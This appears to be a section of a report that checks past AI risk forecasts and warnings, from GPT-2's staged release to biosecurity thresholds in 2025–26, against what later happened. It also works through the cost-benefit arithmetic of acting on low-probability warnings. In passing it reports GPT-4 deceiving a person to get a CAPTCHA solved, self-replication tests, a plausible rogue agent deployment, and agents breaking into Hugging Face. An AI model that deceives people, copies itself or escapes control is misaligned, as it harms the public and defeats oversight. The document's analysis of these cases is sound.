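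This combination is odd because the scenario's AIs speed up research by doing very long tasks alone. If research has sped up without that ability, AI 2027 was roughly right about the pace but wrong about the cause. Anyone using the scenario to predict the next model should therefore be wary of assuming that a missed time-horizon forecast means the rest is late too.

### What underestimating progress says about danger

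The people who predicted AI progress best don't agree about the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave about 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero.

Some of that may be noise. Thirty-eight questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, measure a person's skill only roughly, and a rough measure can hide a weak relationship. But the 2025 survey similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. A person could plausibly be good at predicting next year's scores without having any special insight into whether a superhuman AI would obey its owners.

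Underestimating progress does imply more danger, because people have less time to prepare, and the LEAP experts' forecasts suggest how much more. Take their 2030 figures for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and everything else treated as slow. The overall risk is

0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08% = 0.29%.

If the true chance of rapid progress were twice what these experts estimated, it would be 46% and the risk would be 0.50%. If rapid progress were certain, the risk would be 1%. So correcting even a very large mistake about speed raises their risk estimate only about threefold. The median extinction estimate among the tournament's superforecasters rose similarly, from 0.38% to 1%, on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070.

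Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, according to Astral Codex Ten. But when the tournament's organisers went back to some of their forecasters in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers.

Forecasters can also underestimate what models will be able to do but overestimate the effects. In biology, AI passed the virology test earlier than forecasters predicted, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than predicted. We therefore can't assume that forecasters who underestimated test scores also underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

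The record weakens confidence in very small probability estimates. Superforecasters gave a gold-level Mathematical Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and it happened three years later. If they can misjudge a mathematics contest that badly, it is hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 1% risk. Accounting for this uncertainty can raise the estimate. If your best guess is 0.1%, but you think the right figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, the average of those two figures is about 0.5%, five times your best guess. The average is higher because an upward error can add far more to a small probability than a downward error can subtract.

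## How earlier warnings about coming models turned out

People have warned about coming language models since at least 2019, and several of those warnings are now old enough to check. In most of them, people predicted that models would gain some capability and suggested that harm would follow. Models have since gained most of those capabilities, at least in part. The large harms haven't occurred, though hardly anyone gave a date or a probability for them.

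### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a coherent page of text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI worried that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It didn't predict a catastrophe, and it called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. On familiar topics, GPT-2 wrote something reasonable only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

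OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing size, starting with a version 8% as large as the full model. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered this a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months after announcing it, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But in a survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version already available, so withholding the full model during the last stage gave the public very little extra protection.

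Later models gained the capability OpenAI feared. In 2023, testers found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. Some of the harm has also occurred, since the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025 came from the kinds of deception on OpenAI's list, though GPT-2 itself probably played no part. The warning was several years early, and the harm so far is well short of a catastrophe.

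### GPT-4 and the request for a pause

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that it was "probably not yet capable" of this, but adds that this "may become possible with sufficiently advanced AI systems". However, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC didn't train the model for the task or have the final version, which was better at solving problems. Still, GPT-4 never replicated itself in the wild.

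Many people remember those tests because GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots off websites) by claiming to have poor eyesight. This is the best-known evidence of GPT-4's independence, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's full report describes heavy human help. The same evaluation found that GPT-4 couldn't manage on its own.

Self-replication, the ability ARC tested for, is much closer now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that it would require completing tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5 could then manage tasks that take people about two hours, and GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks that take about one working week. Three years after ARC's test, METR found that companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026.

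Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter has 31,810 signatures. Its main factual claim is that AI systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". Much of the rest consists of questions, which can't be scored for accuracy, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter mostly makes a claim about what is acceptable, that developers shouldn't build such systems until they are confident that the risks are manageable.

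Companies kept training models, but none beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index until Claude 3 Opus did, eleven and a half months later, so the public frontier did not advance for nearly twice as long as the proposed pause. The highest score has since risen from about 126 to 174 without a catastrophe. This counts against the expectation that the first few models beyond GPT-4 would cause disaster, but the letter contains no such prediction.

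### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei gave a US Senate subcommittee a much more specific warning on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described six months of tests with biosecurity experts. The models of the time could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause harm with biology, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years models would fill in "all the missing pieces" if developers didn't put appropriate safeguards in place. The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* doesn't include the condition about safeguards.

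Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. According to his testimony, the number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates would multiply the effective computing power used in training by about 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. That range is wide, and he didn't say how much growth would supply the missing knowledge, so the date rested on the experts' judgment as well as on the trend.

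Amodei's forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In 2023, GPT-4's answers about weapons were often too vague to use. The test scores of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggest that he was about right on when models would have the knowledge. But the laboratory trial of summer 2025 found that models gave beginners no clear benefit, and nobody has shown a benefit from later models. His phrase "all the missing pieces" looks too strong so far, though a "substantial risk" can be real even if the feared event doesn't happen.

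The testimony was about who would be able to carry out a large biological attack, and did not predict that anyone would do it. No such attack is known to have happened.

### The safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to make or obtain biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need" for them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

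The wording follows from Anthropic's rules. Under them, a model needs the higher protection if it reaches the threshold, or if the company hasn't yet shown that it is far enough below. Anthropic therefore switched on the safeguards because it had not proved the model safe enough without them, which is much weaker than proof that the model was dangerous. When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had warned that future models might soon be near the threshold.

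The protections are meant to prevent misuse and theft. Separate language models read requests and answers as they are produced, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays people who find a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets past the blocks. It makes theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Because the weights are so large, copying them out at that speed would give security staff time to notice.

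A month later, on 18 June, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its "High" level, at which a model could give meaningful help to beginners with some relevant training. The document gives no date, but Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that some successors of o3 would reach that level (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*).

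On 17 July, 29 days after the prediction, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 in August. OpenAI was therefore judging whether its own prediction had come true, and it made that judgment as a precaution.

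Test results that autumn were mixed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on obscure practical knowledge about making biological threats, close to the experts' 80%. But every OpenAI model in the comparison did worse than the median scientist at correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) was describing models that "can meaningfully assist biology workflows", but helping working scientists doesn't show that a model could give a beginner their skills.

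A less famous prediction from OpenAI was more accurate. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published that November, states that OpenAI expected models to cross its High threshold for hacking "in the near future". A model rated High could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting serious flaws. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High in both hacking and biology. For hacking, there is evidence besides the company's own rating, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

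| Claim | Date | Forecast window | Capability outcome | Harm outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | February 2019 | None | Partly present; much stronger by GPT-4 | No strong evidence after nine months; real losses from later AI |
| Self-replication "may become possible" | March 2023 | None | Not in GPT-4; a small, fragile version plausible by early 2026 | None known |
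| AI "can pose profound risks" (pause letter) | March 2023 | None | Far stronger models arrived | No catastrophe; too vague to score |
| "Substantial risk" that AI supplies "all the missing pieces" in biology | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Knowledge arrived; practical help to beginners unproven | No known attack |
| "Upcoming" OpenAI models will reach High in biology | June 2025 | None | Treated as High after 29 days, without definitive evidence | No known attack |
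| Models will reach High in hacking | November 2025 | "Near future" | Treated as High by August 2026 | Limited: the Hugging Face attack |

### Denials that came due

People have also been confident that models would not do things they soon did. Amodei told the Senate that two years earlier people had thought the idea of an AI telling a good joke was absurd. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

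The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes agents that struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. It reports that some people expected weaknesses such as losing track of long tasks to limit AI permanently in certain uses. Three years later, the best model's 50% time horizon was about a working week. Long tasks have therefore proved less of a limit than those people expected, though their claim may still hold for some uses.

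Gary Marcus wrote in November 2024 that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, but Epoch's index had been rising more than twice as fast as before since September. He may still have been right that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns, since much of the faster progress came from training them to reason.

| Denial | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | January 2022 | Wrong by 2023 |
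| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is very unlikely (superforecasters, 2.3%) | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Some limits are permanent | 2023 | Much weaker for long software tasks; open elsewhere |
| Language models have reached diminishing returns | November 2024 | Wrong about overall progress |
| AI will match a top virology team only after 2030 (biosecurity experts' median) | 2025 | Had already happened on the chosen test |
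| AI agents will stay unreliable through 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | Marcus counts it as correct, with some reason |

In this small sample, the denial that held up best covered only one year. True statements about current models can also go out of date quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's testers correctly found that GPT-4 was worse than existing tools at finding new security flaws. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was finding such flaws in widely used software.

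### Why the score is hard to read

Vague wording makes a warning hard to prove wrong. "Could" and "may" are compatible with a probability of 1% or 90%. If Amodei's "substantial risk" meant 20%, a beginner still needing expert help in July 2026 was the more likely outcome. If it meant 80%, the same outcome would be a fairly bad miss. Amodei gave no number in his testimony, so his supporters and critics can each assume the one that suits them.

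A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI installed safeguards against biological misuse, so the past year and a half doesn't show what would have happened without them. On the biosecurity experts' 2025 estimates, if AI could help beginners make influenza, the chance of a year without a large epidemic would be 98.75% without strong safeguards and 99.6% with them. These probabilities are so close that one such year couldn't show whether the safeguards had any effect.

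Some evidence avoids this problem. The laboratory trial switched the models' safety filters off, so safeguards can't explain its weak result. Companies could also publish how many serious attempts their filters block, and how far each person had got. If they found almost none, that would suggest few people were trying, and that safeguards were a smaller part of the reason for the lack of incidents.

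The cases in the two tables are mostly famous ones, so the share that came true isn't an estimate of how reliable warnings or denials are in general. People remember the GPT-2 warning because the fear looks quaint now, and the CAPTCHA story because it is creepy. OpenAI's prediction about hacking was easier to overlook because it was one sentence in a long technical document. People also keep repeating a foolish "never" long after they have forgotten a correct "not yet." A general estimate would require collecting all warnings and denials when they were made, before anyone knew the outcomes.

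### Is this crying wolf?

Critics argue that people who have repeatedly warned of disasters that didn't happen no longer deserve attention. This is a good objection to confident warnings. If someone gives five independent disasters a 50% chance each, and those forecasts are right, the chance that none occurs is only about 3%. If they give each disaster a 1% chance instead, it is about 95%, so a record of no disasters is what they would have expected.

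Whether to act on a 1% warning depends on what acting costs. Suppose a developer can delay a model for two months. The delay is worth it if

p × f × H > C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, f is the fraction of that risk the delay removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of waiting. Say that the delay costs the developer and its customers $2 billion and halves the risk, because staff use the time to fix safeguards. To compare deaths with money, this example counts each one as a loss of $1 million, which is far below the figure American regulators use.

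| Catastrophe | Harm | Expected saving if p is 1% | Lowest p that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 billion cyberattack | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 4% |
| An epidemic that kills 2.5 million | $2.5 trillion | $12.5 billion | 0.16% |
| The death of a tenth of humanity | $800 trillion | $4 trillion | 0.0005% |

On these numbers, a warning of a 1% chance of the epidemic clearly justifies a two-month delay, but the same warning of the cyberattack does not. If developers heeded a hundred separate 1% warnings of such an epidemic, the delays would cost $200 billion and save $1.25 trillion on average, even though about 99 of them would be unnecessary. There is a 37% chance that none of the hundred epidemics would have happened even without the delays. Every delay would then look like a false alarm, even though heeding the warnings was the right policy.

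This works only if the 1% is roughly right. If the true figure is 0.01%, each delay saves $125 million on average and costs $2 billion. The track record of the people who gave the warnings therefore matters. They have been fairly good at predicting what models would soon be able to do, which is one reason to take the next such prediction seriously. There is much less evidence on whether they can judge how often a capability leads to mass death, so a listener should be more willing to adjust that part of the estimate.

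Delay can also do harm beyond lost sales. In his testimony, Amodei gave faster cancer treatments as a reason to build AI at all, and argued that if the United States gave up the technology, its adversaries would have it instead. If slower medical progress raised the cost of waiting to $30 billion, the probability of the epidemic would have to be at least 2.4% to justify the delay. If a careless rival released an equally capable model in the meantime, f could be so close to zero that no probability would justify it.

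Cheaper precautions need much less evidence to justify them. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderately to the computing cost of running the model. If filters cost $50 million and halved the risk of the epidemic, they would be worth having even if the probability of the epidemic were 0.004%, or one in 25,000. That is a good reason to switch them on when tests can't rule out a danger.

The developer may arrive at a different threshold, because it pays much of the cost of a delay but suffers only part of the harm. If it paid the whole $2 billion but suffered only a tenth of the damage from the epidemic, it would delay only if the probability were above 1.6%, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. A company could therefore sincerely judge a warning too weak to act on even when acting on it would benefit the public.
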